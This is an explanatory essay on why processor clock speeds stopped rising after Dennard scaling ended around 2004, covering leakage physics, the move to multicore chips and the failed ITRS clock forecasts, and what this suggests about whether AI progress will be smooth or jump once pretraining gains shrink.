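# Microprocessor performance after the end of Dennard scaling, and what it suggests for AI when pretraining gains shrink

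## What changed in processors in the mid-2000s, and the question it raises for AI

Dennard scaling is the rule that power per unit of chip area stays constant when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and voltage together. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked it out in the early 1970s. For about thirty years, it let manufacturers make each generation of processors faster while keeping heat tolerable. The rule stopped holding in the mid-2000s. Clock speeds levelled off, and further growth in computing came from chips with several processing units, chips built for particular kinds of work, and software that splits a job into parts that run at the same time.

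Whether computing performance as a whole slowed down, jumped, or carried on as before depends heavily on what one measures. The question also matters to people who forecast AI, because until about 2024 most gains in language models came from one training method, and developers have since relied more on another.

### Transistors, clocks, cores and threads

A processor is a circuit of transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. A modern chip has billions of them. The circuit carries out simple instructions, such as adding two numbers or fetching an item from memory. A regular signal called the clock keeps the switches in step. Clock speed is the number of clock cycles per second, measured in megahertz (millions) or gigahertz (billions).

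Clock speed is only one part of how fast a program runs. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), a study by an American scientific advisory body, breaks the speed of a single processor into three components, which combine like this:

time = number of instructions / (instructions per cycle × clock speed)

A program of 6 billion instructions takes two seconds on a 3-gigahertz processor that completes one instruction per cycle. Doubling either the clock speed or the number of instructions completed per cycle halves the time. Marketing campaigns used clock speed alone to represent performance, which the committee considered misleading. The peak number of instructions per cycle can also be misleading. IBM's Power 7 could complete up to six, but sophisticated processors of that kind averaged slightly more than one on many programs.

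A core is a complete processing unit, and a multicore chip has several. A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core works through in order. A traditional program has one thread, so a second core does not speed it up. The second core can run another program at the same time, or share the first program's work if a programmer has divided it into several threads. Engineers therefore distinguish single-thread performance, the speed of one sequential program, from throughput, the amount of work a machine finishes per unit of time when many tasks run at once. A chip can double its throughput with no change in single-thread performance.

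Engineers compare machines by running a benchmark, a standard set of programs, and recording how long each machine takes or how much work it completes. Adding cores to a chip doesn't improve its score on a single-threaded benchmark, but its score on one that runs many copies of a program at once may rise nearly in proportion to the number of cores.

Two trends drove the long rise in processor speed, and people often confuse them. Moore's law describes growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years (Ghose, 2024, *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures*). Under Dennard scaling, a transistor's area and power consumption both halved with each new manufacturing generation, so twice as many transistors fitted into the same space and drew the same total power.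 Smaller transistors also switch faster, so clock speeds could rise too.

While Moore's law and Dennard scaling both held, computers got faster as transistor counts rose, and "Moore's law" became a popular name for both trends. After about 2004, transistor counts kept rising, but voltage could no longer fall in step with transistor size, and each increase in clock speed now produced extra heat. The trend that ended was therefore Dennard scaling, not Moore's law. Dennard scaling had let chips run the extra transistors at high speed without using much more power.

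### From rising clocks to chips built for AI

According to the computer architect John Hennessy (2020), clock speeds rose from about 3 megahertz to about 4 gigahertz over the history of the microprocessor, a factor of more than a thousand. Software developers benefited with almost no effort, since old programs ran faster on new machines without changes. The National Research Council's committee argued that this convenience dampened interest in other designs, because a technically better machine that could not run existing software had little chance against a general-purpose processor that kept improving.

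In 2002 Intel still talked publicly of taking its Pentium 4 design to 10 gigahertz. By early 2004, AnandTech noted, an Intel presentation described 2005 to 2010 as an era of multicore chips instead.

The break became public on May 7, 2004, when The Register reported in *Intel to 'ditch' Pentium 4 core after Prescott* that Intel would cancel Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and its server counterpart, Jayhawk. Both had been due in the second quarter of 2005. According to the internetnews.com report *Intel Changes Course on Desktop, Server Chips*, both were single-core designs, and Intel had already moved the engineers to other work.

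Intel gave two explanations for dropping Tejas. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that dual-core chips were ahead of schedule, so it made no sense to have customers standardize on Tejas and then replace it almost at once. Soon afterwards Intel's president, Paul Otellini, attributed the decision to heat. In CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion*, he described "a hard right-hand turn" in the company's plans and said the old course would have run into a "power wall", since nobody could ship desktop processors that drew 150 watts. The accounts are compatible, but Otellini's is more informative because the faster dual-core schedule explains only why Intel was able to drop Tejas, not why it gave up on single-core designs altogether.

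Multicore chips were available for years before the single-core approach reached its limits, but they were less attractive while single cores kept getting faster. Ghose traces the first commercial one to 1982, when National Semiconductor put two small cores on a chip for embedded devices. Researchers at Stanford set out many features of the modern design in 1996, and IBM's POWER4, with two cores at 1.1 gigahertz, became the first commercial multicore processor for larger computers.

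Intel (2005) announced on April 18 that Dell and two smaller manufacturers had begun selling PCs with its first dual-core processor, a $999 part for hobbyists that ran at 3.2 gigahertz. The mainstream version, the Pentium D, followed three weeks later at 2.8 to 3.2 gigahertz, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel launches Pentium D dual-core processor*. Both had lower clock speeds than the fastest single-core Pentium 4, which ran at 3.8 gigahertz. The first generation of the next family, the Core 2 Duo, reached only 2.67 gigahertz. Manufacturers were trading clock speed for a second core, though the drop in clock speed overstates the loss in each core's performance where a new design completes more instructions per cycle. Later multicore chips returned to high clock speeds.

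Chipmakers now used the extra transistors from Moore's law to add cores rather than make each core faster. This moved part of the burden of improving performance from hardware to software because, as MIT Technology Review noted, someone had to work out how to program for the additional cores.

Graphics processors (GPUs) took the same idea further. Drawing an image means applying one operation to a great many points, so a GPU has a large number of simple units that work in parallel. In 2007 Nvidia released its CUDA programming tools, which made it much easier to use these chips for general calculation. GPUs suit neural networks, the basis of modern AI, because neural networks mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Chips designed specifically for AI followed, including Google's tensor processing unit, which the company began using in its data centers in 2015. In the abstract of a 2018 conference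 talk, David Patterson, one of the field's leading architects, described machine learning researchers whose demand for training computation grew tenfold each year. Hennessy and Patterson's *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture* later named hardware for specific domains among the innovations that would lead the way.

### Three things a trend can do at a handoff

In a paradigm handoff, growth passes from one method, whose returns are shrinking, to another. Several handoffs happened after 2004, as growth passed from clock speed to cores, and from general processors to GPUs and then to AI chips. At each handoff, performance can keep growing at its old rate, kink, or jump. In a kink, the growth rate changes permanently but the level does not change suddenly. In a jump, also called a discontinuity, the level suddenly rises well above the old trend.

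History offers examples of all three. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 technological trends to see how often progress jumps. In telecommunications, the product of bandwidth and distance grew from 1840 to 2015 without a jump worth ten years of progress, even though the underlying technology changed several times. The trend in land speed records kinked around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, going from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. The transatlantic telegraph of 1858 was an enormous jump, because the fastest way to send a short message across the ocean had until then been by ship.

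Jumps and kinks can also come together. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity (conduction without electrical resistance) by as much as the old trend would have in 140 years, and the record then climbed more than ten times as fast as before. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends with a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She offered this as a quick observation that needed checking. The group had also searched specifically for trends with jumps, so its counts don't measure how common jumps are in general.

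Grace's account of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how switching to a new technology can produce a jump even when the technology itself improves gradually. Aircraft had been getting faster year by year since 1903, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the ocean until a plane could fly far enough. By then, planes were about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. If the first planes had had the range, they would have entered the record at roughly the speed of a ship, and the graph would have shown a change in slope instead of a jump. So a new method may cause a jump if it has to pass some separate threshold first, while one that can compete from its early days tends to change only the slope.

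AI Impacts measures the size of a jump in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* calculates how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce the progress made since the last record, then subtracts the years that actually passed. Suppose a quantity was 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and is now 800. The 200-unit increase would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate, and subtracting the five years that passed gives a discontinuity of 95 years.

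Computing performance usually grows by a percentage each year, not by a fixed amount. For a trend of that kind the same reasoning gives:

years = ln(jump factor) / ln(1 + earlier annual growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the jump factor is the new level divided by the level the old trend predicted for that date. Suppose scores on a benchmark have been growing by 40 percent a year, and one year after the last record a new chip scores four times that record. The trend predicted 1.4 times the record, so the jump factor is 4/1.4, or about 2.9, and by the formula the chip is 3.1 years ahead of the trend. If scores had been growing by only 10 percent a year, the same chip would have been 13.5 years ahead.

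AI Impacts calls a jump moderate if it equals at least 10 years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least 100 years. This standard is demanding in a fast-moving field, so on the invented benchmark with 40 percent annual growth, a chip would have to score about 29 times the trend value to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Smaller jumps can still matter a lot to the people who buy the chips.

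The formula does not detect abrupt changes in growth rate. If growth on the same benchmark fell from 40 percent to 10 percent a year, no single year would show a jump, yet after a decade scores would be about one eleventh of the level the old trend predicted. A long stall followed by a leap back to the old trend also doesn't count as a discontinuity, because the new level is what the trend predicted, though people who lived through it might consider it one.

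How abrupt a change looks also depends a good deal on the measure. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in what it called product features, such as the size of ships or the firing rate of guns, compared with 0.7 in its other trends. The processor record has a milder form of the same problem. The National Research Council's committee used clock speed to measure performance when it graphed the break of 2004. That is close to the least favorable measure for a period in which manufacturers had stopped pursuing clock speed.

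### The question about AI

Pretraining means training a language model to predict text in a very large collection. Developers found that models improved at this fairly steadily as they increased model size, data and computing power, and until about 2024 pretraining was the main source of progress. Reasoning training applies reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The resulting model works through problems step by step before it answers.

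People disagree about how AI would advance if the gains from more pretraining shrank and further progress depended on reasoning training and methods nobody has found yet. Some expect more sudden advances, because a new method could deliver at once what used to take years of scaling. Others expect stalls, because a new method might not be found by the time the old one stops producing large gains. Still others expect smooth transitions between methods, with developers shifting effort to the next one before the last is exhausted.

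The disagreement bears on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly and evenly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a long-running debate between two AI safety researchers, Paul Christiano, who leans toward a gradual takeoff, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden one. Christiano defines a gradual takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to a textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety center, continuous progress would give people more warning and more time to prepare safety measures and rules before AI systems become extremely powerful.

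## Why clock speeds stopped rising

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat, as Intel's president said when the company dropped Tejas. A processor turns all the power it draws into heat, and a cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as the chip produces it. The National Research Council committee put the limit for air cooling at about 130 watts, and its data for 1985 to 2010 include no microprocessor much above that figure. Processors reached the limit in the early 2000s because supply voltages were no longer falling as they had before, and because designers had for years been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed.

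### Dennard's rule, step by step

A logic gate is a group of a few transistors that performs one elementary operation, such as giving an output of 1 only when both its inputs are 1. In CMOS circuits, the type that most processors have used since the mid-1980s, a gate uses energy mainly when its output switches. The power that a given area of chip draws is therefore roughly:

power per area = gates per area × switches per gate per second × energy per switch

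The energy a gate uses each time it switches is proportional to C × V², where V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the electric charge the gate has to move to change its output by one volt.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions by the same factor, k, and divide its voltages by k as well. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, because a lower voltage acts across a shorter distance. The other results follow:

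| Quantity | New value relative to old | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions and voltage | 1/k | By design |
| Current | 1/k | Same current per unit of width, but a narrower transistor |
| Capacitance | 1/k | Area falls by k², but the insulating layer is k times thinner |
| Delay of a gate | 1/k | The charge to move (C × V) falls by k², the current only by k |
| Power of a gate | 1/k² | Voltage × current |
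| Power per unit of area | 1 | A gate's power and its area both fall by k² |

Energy per switch, C × V², falls by k³, while gates per area rise by k² and switching speed rises by k. Power per area is the product of the three, so it changes by a factor of k² × k × 1/k³ = 1, which means it stays constant. The paper concluded that the cooling problem would stay essentially the same even if engineers put many more circuits on a chip.

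In practice, k was about 1.4 per manufacturing generation, which halves the area of each transistor. For example, if a chip with 100 million gates runs at 1 gigahertz and draws 50 watts, a chip of the same size one generation later holds 196 million gates and runs at 1.4 gigahertz. Each switch takes 36 percent of the earlier energy, so the new chip still draws 50 watts (50 × 1.96 × 1.4 × 0.36) but can do 2.7 times as much work per second. In a talk, the Intel engineer Ronen (2001) rounded the ideal generation to twice the transistors, 1.5 times the clock speed and three times the performance, all at the same power.

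The IBM team tested the rule with k = 5, shrinking a transistor's channel from 5 micrometers to 1. After they rescaled voltage and current by five, measurements from the small transistor closely matched those from the large one. They also found that some properties did not scale. Thinner wires have more resistance, so a signal takes as long to cross a shrunken wire as the original, while the gates at either end get faster. A transistor that is switched off also still passes a small current, which does not shrink with everything else. Dennard and colleagues wrote that designers of room-temperature chips would have to accept this leakage, and they worried about it mostly for memory chips. Leakage was the main reason the rule failed thirty years later.

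### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier holds the electrons back. But electrons in a warm material have a spread of energies, and a few always have enough to get over the barrier. This trickle is the leakage current. It falls exponentially as the barrier gets higher, and the temperature, not the size of the transistor, determines how steeply. At the temperatures of a working chip, the relation is roughly:

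leakage current ∝ 10^(−threshold voltage / 100 millivolts)

Each cut of 100 millivolts in the threshold therefore multiplies leakage by about ten. The National Research Council committee noted that thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was then so small that engineers could ignore it. They could also ignore the first several tenfold increases. But at a threshold of 300 millivolts, leakage is 100,000 times its original level.

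Engineers could have lowered the supply voltage and kept the threshold voltage fixed, but a gate's speed depends roughly on the gap between the two. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, cutting the supply from 1.2 to 0.86 volts, as Dennard's rule would require for one generation, shrinks the gap from 0.9 to 0.56 volts and slows the gate. Cooling the chip well below room temperature would reduce leakage, but the committee judged that the cost and power use of refrigeration would usually outweigh the gain.

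So designers had to balance switching energy against leakage. A lower threshold voltage permits a lower supply voltage at the same speed, which saves switching energy but increases leakage. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues explained in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 percent of switching power. The optimum is broad, and leakage anywhere from 20 to 100 percent of switching power adds less than 10 percent to the energy used. Designers of the fast chips of the time therefore deliberately accepted high leakage to reduce total power. Once they had reached the optimum, cutting both voltages further would have increased total power.

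Chipmakers reached that point over two generations, each named by a length in nanometers that once roughly matched the smallest feature on the chip. According to the committee, leakage began to constrain designs at about 130 nanometers, a generation that went on sale around 2001, and had grown enough to affect the power of whole chips by 90 nanometers, around 2004. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) also reported that leakage had become a significant part of total power in hot, fast 90-nanometer chips with supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts. The paper described a second obstacle, which was that the insulating layer under the control terminal had become so thin that electrons were tunnelling through it. Dennard and his colleagues expected no further thinning unless a new insulating material succeeded.

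### One generation at a fixed voltage

If voltage stays fixed while dimensions shrink by k, the energy per switch falls only by k, because capacitance still falls but V² does not. Power per area then changes by k² × k × 1/k, or k², and roughly doubles in one generation. The imaginary 50-watt chip now has these options:

| | Old chip | New chip, Dennard scaling | New chip, fixed voltage, full speed | New chip, fixed voltage, old power budget |
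|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gates in use (millions) | 100 | 196 | 196 | 100 |
| Clock speed (gigahertz) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Relative energy per switch | 1 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power (watts) | 50 | 50 | 98 | 50 |
| Relative work per second | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

At full speed the chip draws 98 watts, and its successor would draw almost 200, well beyond what air cooling can handle. Dennard and colleagues likewise calculated in 2006 that two generations of scaling at constant voltage would quadruple power density. To stay within 50 watts, the designer can run half the gates at 1.4 gigahertz or all of them at 0.7 gigahertz. Either way, the chip does 1.4 times the work of the old one, because each operation takes 1.4 times less energy and the power limit is the same.

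Over five generations, or about a decade, a gain of 2.7 times per generation multiplies potential work by about 150, while a gain of 1.4 times multiplies it by a little over 5. Real chips fell between these cases because many designers kept lowering the supply voltage slightly and accepted slower gates as a result.

### How designers had outrun the rule

Leakage explains why power became hard to control after about 2001, but processors had been getting hotter long before then. *CPU DB*, by Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, compiles data on 790 processors from 17 manufacturers. Power density rose more than 32-fold from 1985, when Intel released the 386, to 2005. Under strict Dennard scaling, it would have stayed constant.

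Part of the increase came from voltage. Chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s so that new chips would work with existing systems. This was possible because the switch to CMOS had just cut power by roughly a factor of ten. Voltage then fell, but only as the square root of feature size, according to Danowitz and colleagues. González (2018), in *Trends in Processor Architecture*, gives a matching figure of about 15 percent per generation, compared with the 30 percent that Dennard scaling called for. The higher voltage made gates faster and less sensitive to electrical noise. But when voltage falls this slowly, energy per switch falls by a factor of k² instead of k³, so power density rises by a factor of 1.4 per generation even if clock speed rises only as fast as gate speed.

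Clock speeds rose faster than transistor speeds. A processor works through instructions on an assembly line called the pipeline, and each stage has to finish within one clock cycle. Designers can make the clock run faster with the same transistors by dividing the work into more, shorter stages. The 386 had a two-stage pipeline, while the Prescott version of Intel's Pentium 4 had more than 30 stages.

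Engineers measure the length of a clock cycle in gate delays. The usual unit is the time an inverter, a simple gate, takes to switch four copies of itself. If designers had relied on Dennard scaling alone, the number of gate delays per cycle would have stayed constant. The National Research Council committee reported that it fell from 60–90 at the end of the 1980s to 12–25 in 2003–2004. As a result, clock speed doubled with each generation instead of rising by a factor of 1.4. Danowitz and colleagues estimated that if clocks had followed gate speed alone, processors in 2012 would have run at about 500 megahertz.

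Shorter stages use more energy because each boundary between them needs extra circuits to hold intermediate results. A long pipeline also requires the processor to predict which instructions will come next, and when a prediction is wrong, it discards the work in progress. According to González, some studies in the early 2000s found that the fastest design had around 50 stages, but later studies that accounted for power favored far fewer, and chips settled at 10 to 20.

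Designers also had little left to gain from putting fewer gates in each stage, because every stage needs at least a few. Once they stopped shortening the cycle, clock growth would have dropped from about 2 times per generation to about 1.4, even if voltage had kept falling on schedule. With two-year generations, that is a drop from 41 to 18 percent a year. The voltage problem turned this slowdown into a near halt. Gates kept getting faster after 2004, but designers used much of the improvement to do more work in each cycle. By 2009, the industry's roadmap projected that the fastest clocks would no more than double per decade.

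### The rising cost of a faster core

Higher clock speed was attractive partly because the other way to speed up a core, adding transistors, gave poor returns. Fred Pollack, who directed Intel's microprocessor research labs, made this point in a 1999 keynote, *New Microarchitecture Challenges in the Coming Generations of CMOS Process Technologies*. Pollack's rule holds that a core's performance grows roughly as the square root of its size, so doubling the transistors improves performance by about 40 to 50 percent.

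After removing the effect of better manufacturing, Danowitz and colleagues found that performance across the database's 790 processors rose as the 0.46 power of core area and the 0.37 power of transistor count. Doubling the area therefore raised performance by about 38 percent, and doubling the transistors raised it by about 29 percent. The gain from area is close to Pollack's rule, but the gain from transistors is noticeably smaller.

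A bigger core uses most of its extra transistors to find instructions in a single program that it can run at the same time. Such instructions are scarce, so the core has to search further ahead for each additional one. A bigger core also needs more wiring, because the number of wires required to link every calculating unit directly to every other rises with the square of the number of units.

Power grew much faster than speed. The National Research Council committee, drawing on work by Grochowski, Ronen and colleagues at Intel, reported this relationship for Intel's processors from the i486 of 1989 to the Pentium 4:

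power ∝ performance^1.73

On the same manufacturing technology, a Pentium 4 would be about 6 times as fast as an i486 and draw 23 times as much power. Nobody built both chips on the same technology, so the engineers had to chain comparisons together. Grochowski and Annavaram, in *Energy per Instruction Trends in Intel® Microprocessors*, described the method. Intel made both the Pentium and the Pentium Pro on its 0.6-micrometer process, for example, and the Pentium Pro scored 1.8 times as high while using 3.3 times the power, after an adjustment for voltage. Multiplying such ratios from pair to pair gives estimates for the whole family, as if Intel had built every chip on its 65-nanometer process:

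| Processor | Power (i486 = 1) | Speed (i486 = 1) | Energy per instruction (nanojoules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i486 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Pentium | 2.7 | 2.0 | 14 |
| Pentium Pro | 9 | 3.6 | 24 |
| Pentium 4, first version | 23 | 6.0 | 38 |
| Pentium 4, 65-nanometer version | 38 | 7.9 | 48 |
| Core Duo, one core | 8 | 7.7 | 11 |

With the last Pentium 4 included, the exponent was 1.75. The Core Duo was an exception, as one of its cores nearly matched the speed of the last Pentium 4 on about a fifth of the power. It came from Intel's laptop line, whose designers had used shorter pipelines, got more work out of each cycle and shut off the clock to idle circuits. Grochowski and Annavaram left the laptop chips out of their fitted curve, so the exponent describes Intel's desktop designs and is not a law of physics. Single cores still had room to improve in 2006, though much of the Core Duo's saving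 came from removing extra energy use that earlier desktop designs had introduced.

### Why two slower cores beat one fast core

Both relationships favor multicore chips when the work divides into independent parts. By Pollack's rule, a core half the size delivers about 71 percent of the performance. Two of these smaller cores fit in the space of the original and together do about 1.4 times as much work in the same time.

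A core's power use rises with its speed raised to the power 1.73, so a core running at half speed needs only 30 percent of the power. Two such cores match the original core's total output on 60 percent of its power. If the two cores together use as much power as the original, each can run at 67 percent of the original speed, and the pair does 1.34 times the work. But a program that can use only one core then runs a third slower.

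A slower circuit can run at a lower voltage, which saves energy because the energy of each operation depends on the square of the voltage. Horowitz and colleagues applied the same argument to parts of a processor, where two units at half speed use less power than one at full speed. Distributing the work and collecting the results usually takes a modest amount of energy, and the method helps only if there is enough parallel work to keep both units busy.

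Dennard and colleagues were fairly hopeful about this route in 2006. They projected that a modest cut in voltage would let designers put four times as many processors on a chip between the 65- and 32-nanometer generations, each about 32 percent faster, with no increase in total power. Throughput would rise 5.3 times in two generations, compared with about 7.5 times under Dennard scaling and 2 times at a fixed voltage. The projection assumed that manufacturers could make transistors with nearly identical threshold voltages. At the time, leakage varied tenfold from chip to chip, which forced designers to use higher voltages.

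Multicore chips also reach this power limit, though later, because adding cores doesn't make each transistor more efficient. At a fixed voltage and clock speed, doubling the number of cores each generation raises power by a factor of 1.4, since the chip has twice as many gates and each switch uses only 29 percent less energy. Horowitz and colleagues reasoned that to hold power constant, designers would have to keep lowering voltage slowly, leave a growing share of the chip idle (which engineers later called dark silicon), or make chips smaller.

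Slowing the cores further helps only up to a point. The National Research Council committee estimated that simpler cores could cut energy per instruction by at most a factor of about 10 from the level of a chip like the Pentium 4. Beyond that, performance would fall faster than energy. Lowering the voltage also has a limit. According to Horowitz and colleagues, circuits that run below the threshold voltage are 100 to 1,000 times slower than efficient low-voltage designs but save only half the energy per operation. The committee concluded in 2011 that power would limit the growth of all computing systems, including highly parallel ones, within a decade.

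### When Dennard scaling ended

Published dates for the end of Dennard scaling range over about a decade, largely because they refer to different events. Horowitz and colleagues looked at supply voltage, which began to level out at the 130-nanometer generation in most chips and one generation earlier, around 2000, in the fastest processors. A date of about 2004 matches when leakage became a serious part of chip power and Intel cancelled its Tejas processor. Danowitz and colleagues say processors had hit the power wall "by roughly 2005", when the industry was changing its designs. Some computer architects, who plot power per square millimeter, see Dennard scaling slow markedly from 2007 and almost disappear by 2012.

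The later dates are harder to interpret because power per square millimeter depends on design as well as on the transistors. Designers can hold it down for years by shortening pipelines and switching off idle circuits, even after voltage has stopped following the rule. The end date also depends on how the rule is defined. If voltage must fall in proportion to size, the industry broke the rule throughout the 5-volt years and followed it only loosely afterward. If each generation need only bring some drop in voltage and a large saving in energy, the rule stopped holding gradually, over several generations, and has no single end date. Clock speeds stopped rising early in that period because desktop processors were already close to the limit of air cooling, so even a partial loss of the usual energy savings left no room for faster clocks.

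## What the industry's forecasts said and what happened

A year before clock speeds stalled, the chip industry's forecast still showed them climbing steeply, even though engineers had known about leakage since Dennard's 1974 paper. That forecast was the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which chipmakers, their suppliers, government laboratories and universities wrote together. A new edition came out every odd year, with a smaller update in between, and looked about 15 years ahead. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) counted 839 contributors to the 2001 edition from Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Companies and governments used the roadmap to decide which research to fund.

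### Four editions compared with real chips

Each edition has a table of the highest clock speed its authors expected from processors in volume production. In gigahertz, four of them compare like this:

| Edition | For 2005 | For 2007 | For the last year covered | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 3.5 | about 5.0 (interpolated) | 13.5 in 2014 | 17% |
| 2001 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 28.8 in 2016 | 21% |
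| 2003 | 5.2 | 9.3 | 53.2 in 2018 | 21% |
| 2007 | – | 4.7 | 14.3 in 2022 | 8% |

In 2005 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, and according to Hennessy, clock speeds were still only about 4 gigahertz in 2020. The 2003 forecast for 2018 was therefore about 13 times too high.

The oldest of these forecasts was the most accurate for 2005. Its figures, which appear in the ITRS update for 2000, *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics*, at first looked too cautious. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chipmakers were already reaching 2.1 gigahertz, a speed the 1999 table had forecast for 2002. The committees responded by raising their numbers, and ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised them again, lifting the figure for 2007 from 6.7 to 9.3 gigahertz. Both revisions made the forecast less accurate because the committees were extrapolating from the years when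 designers had raised clock speeds fastest.

The industry remained optimistic after Intel cancelled Tejas. Fourteen months later, in July 2005, *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) quoted Bob Doering of Texas Instruments, a member of the roadmap committee, who called the 2005 proposal "significantly more aggressive than previous versions on several key scaling parameters". Doering wasn't speaking about clock speeds in particular, but the 2005 edition of the roadmap still forecast that they would grow about 17 percent a year until 2022.

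ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) corrected the forecast, restarting the clock table at 4.7 gigahertz and cutting expected growth to about 8 percent a year. It explained in a footnote that clocks had recently slowed and that designers would have to trade speed against power to keep a chip within 200 watts. The new figures were still too high; the one for 2015, 8.5 gigahertz, was roughly double what processors achieved. Later editions cut the growth rate to about 4 percent a year, but the committees also changed how they defined the clock figure, so the levels are hard to compare with those in earlier editions.

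### The slowdown that the 2001 committee did expect

One later book on chip technology gives the 2001 edition's projection as 41 percent a year. The edition's own table doesn't support that. It runs from 1,684 megahertz in 2001 to 6,739 megahertz in 2007, which gives:

growth per year = (6,739 / 1,684)^(1/6) − 1 = 26 percent

The largest one-year increase in the table, from 2001 to 2002, is only 38 percent. The 41 percent probably refers to the historical trend, since anything that doubles every two years grows by 41 percent a year. In *ITRS-2001 Overview*, Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, plotted that trend next to his group's new model, in which clock speeds would double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years afterwards. The committee predicted a much smaller slowdown than the one that occurred.

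ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) forecast a slowdown in clock speed growth because about half of past growth had come from shortening pipeline stages, which could not get much shorter. A clock cycle lasted 32 gate delays in the 180-nanometer generation and 26 in the next. Circuits cannot form a clean clock pulse in less than 6 to 8 delays, and storing the result of each stage takes another 2 or 3. The time needed to read from the nearest memory or add two long numbers made 14 to 16 delays a practical minimum. The forecast therefore held the cycle at 16 delays from the 90-nanometer generation onward, after which clock speeds would rise only as fast as transistor speeds. It also predicted that marketing would shift from clock speed to throughput.

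The error came from the forecast's assumptions about transistors. The committee took the historical improvement in transistor speed, 17 percent a year, as a goal and worked out the voltages and currents needed to meet it. In the device table that Kahng presented, the threshold voltage of a fast transistor falls from 0.19 volts in 2001 to 0.05 in 2007 and almost to zero by 2016. Leakage rises a hundredfold by 2007 and another tenfold by 2016. According to the ITRS, processors built from such transistors with existing design methods would exceed their power limit more than 20 times over by the end of the forecast. The 2001 edition thus quantified the heat problem, but it treated the problem as a challenge for designers to overcome and left the clock targets unchanged.

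The forecasters also assumed generous cooling. Allan and colleagues listed a power allowance for a high-performance chip of 130 watts in 2001, already about the practical limit for air cooling, rising to 288 watts in 2016.

By 2003 the ITRS forecasts for voltage, clock speed and power were no longer consistent with each other. The 2003 edition put the supply voltage of high-performance chips in 2007 at 1.1 volts, up from 0.7 in the 2001 edition, which multiplies the energy of each switch by (1.1/0.7)², or about 2.5. It also raised the forecast clock speed for 2007 by 38 percent. Together, the two revisions mean that a given circuit would draw about 3.4 times as much power as in the earlier forecast, yet the allowance for the whole chip stayed at about 190 watts. Designers could have closed the gap only by making chips with far less switching activity.

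Much of the increase in the clock forecast seems to come from the committees assuming 12 gate delays per cycle instead of 16, which by itself makes a clock a third faster. They adopted this longer pipeline shortly before Intel abandoned its own long-pipeline designs. Different working groups wrote the chapters on devices and design, which may be why a pessimistic voltage forecast and an optimistic clock forecast appeared in the same edition.

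Some numbers in more cautious projections turned out nearly right, but they are not good evidence of foresight. The 1999 table has a separate line for signals that cross the whole chip, which reaches only 3.6 gigahertz in 2014. That line reflected slow wires, a problem that designers were already avoiding by letting long signals take several cycles. Kahng also showed a scenario without design innovations, in which clocks reached 3.4 gigahertz in 2005 and 4.8 in 2008. It came close for 2005, but its clocks kept doubling every six years and reached 9.6 gigahertz by about 2014.

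### Targets, predictions and Dennard's reply

Sebastian Nickel investigated whether the industry had predicted the end of Dennard scaling for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. He found that the physics was common knowledge. In 1995, Dennard and two colleagues published guidelines for shrinking transistors up to 2004. The guidelines explained why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and Dennard and his colleagues expected leakage and tunnelling to remain manageable over that period. A standard textbook warned in both its 1995 and 2003 editions that power was becoming the dominant concern in chip design and that no new technology seemed ready to relieve it.

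Nickel was puzzled that the roadmaps up to 2005 contained such optimistic figures for clock speed and voltage, even though several editions listed reasons why clock speeds could not keep doubling with each generation. The roadmaps did not include a maximum power draw for a chip until 2007. Nickel wrote to people in the industry to ask whether the 2007 revisions showed a failure of prediction, or whether the earlier numbers had been ambitious targets that the committees kept until they had to admit they could not meet them.

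Most of the replies explained the physics again, and only Dennard addressed the question. He wrote that he could not comment on wishful thinking versus hard facts and that predicting the future is difficult. He added, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game", and gave Texas Instruments as an example of a company that had quit too early.

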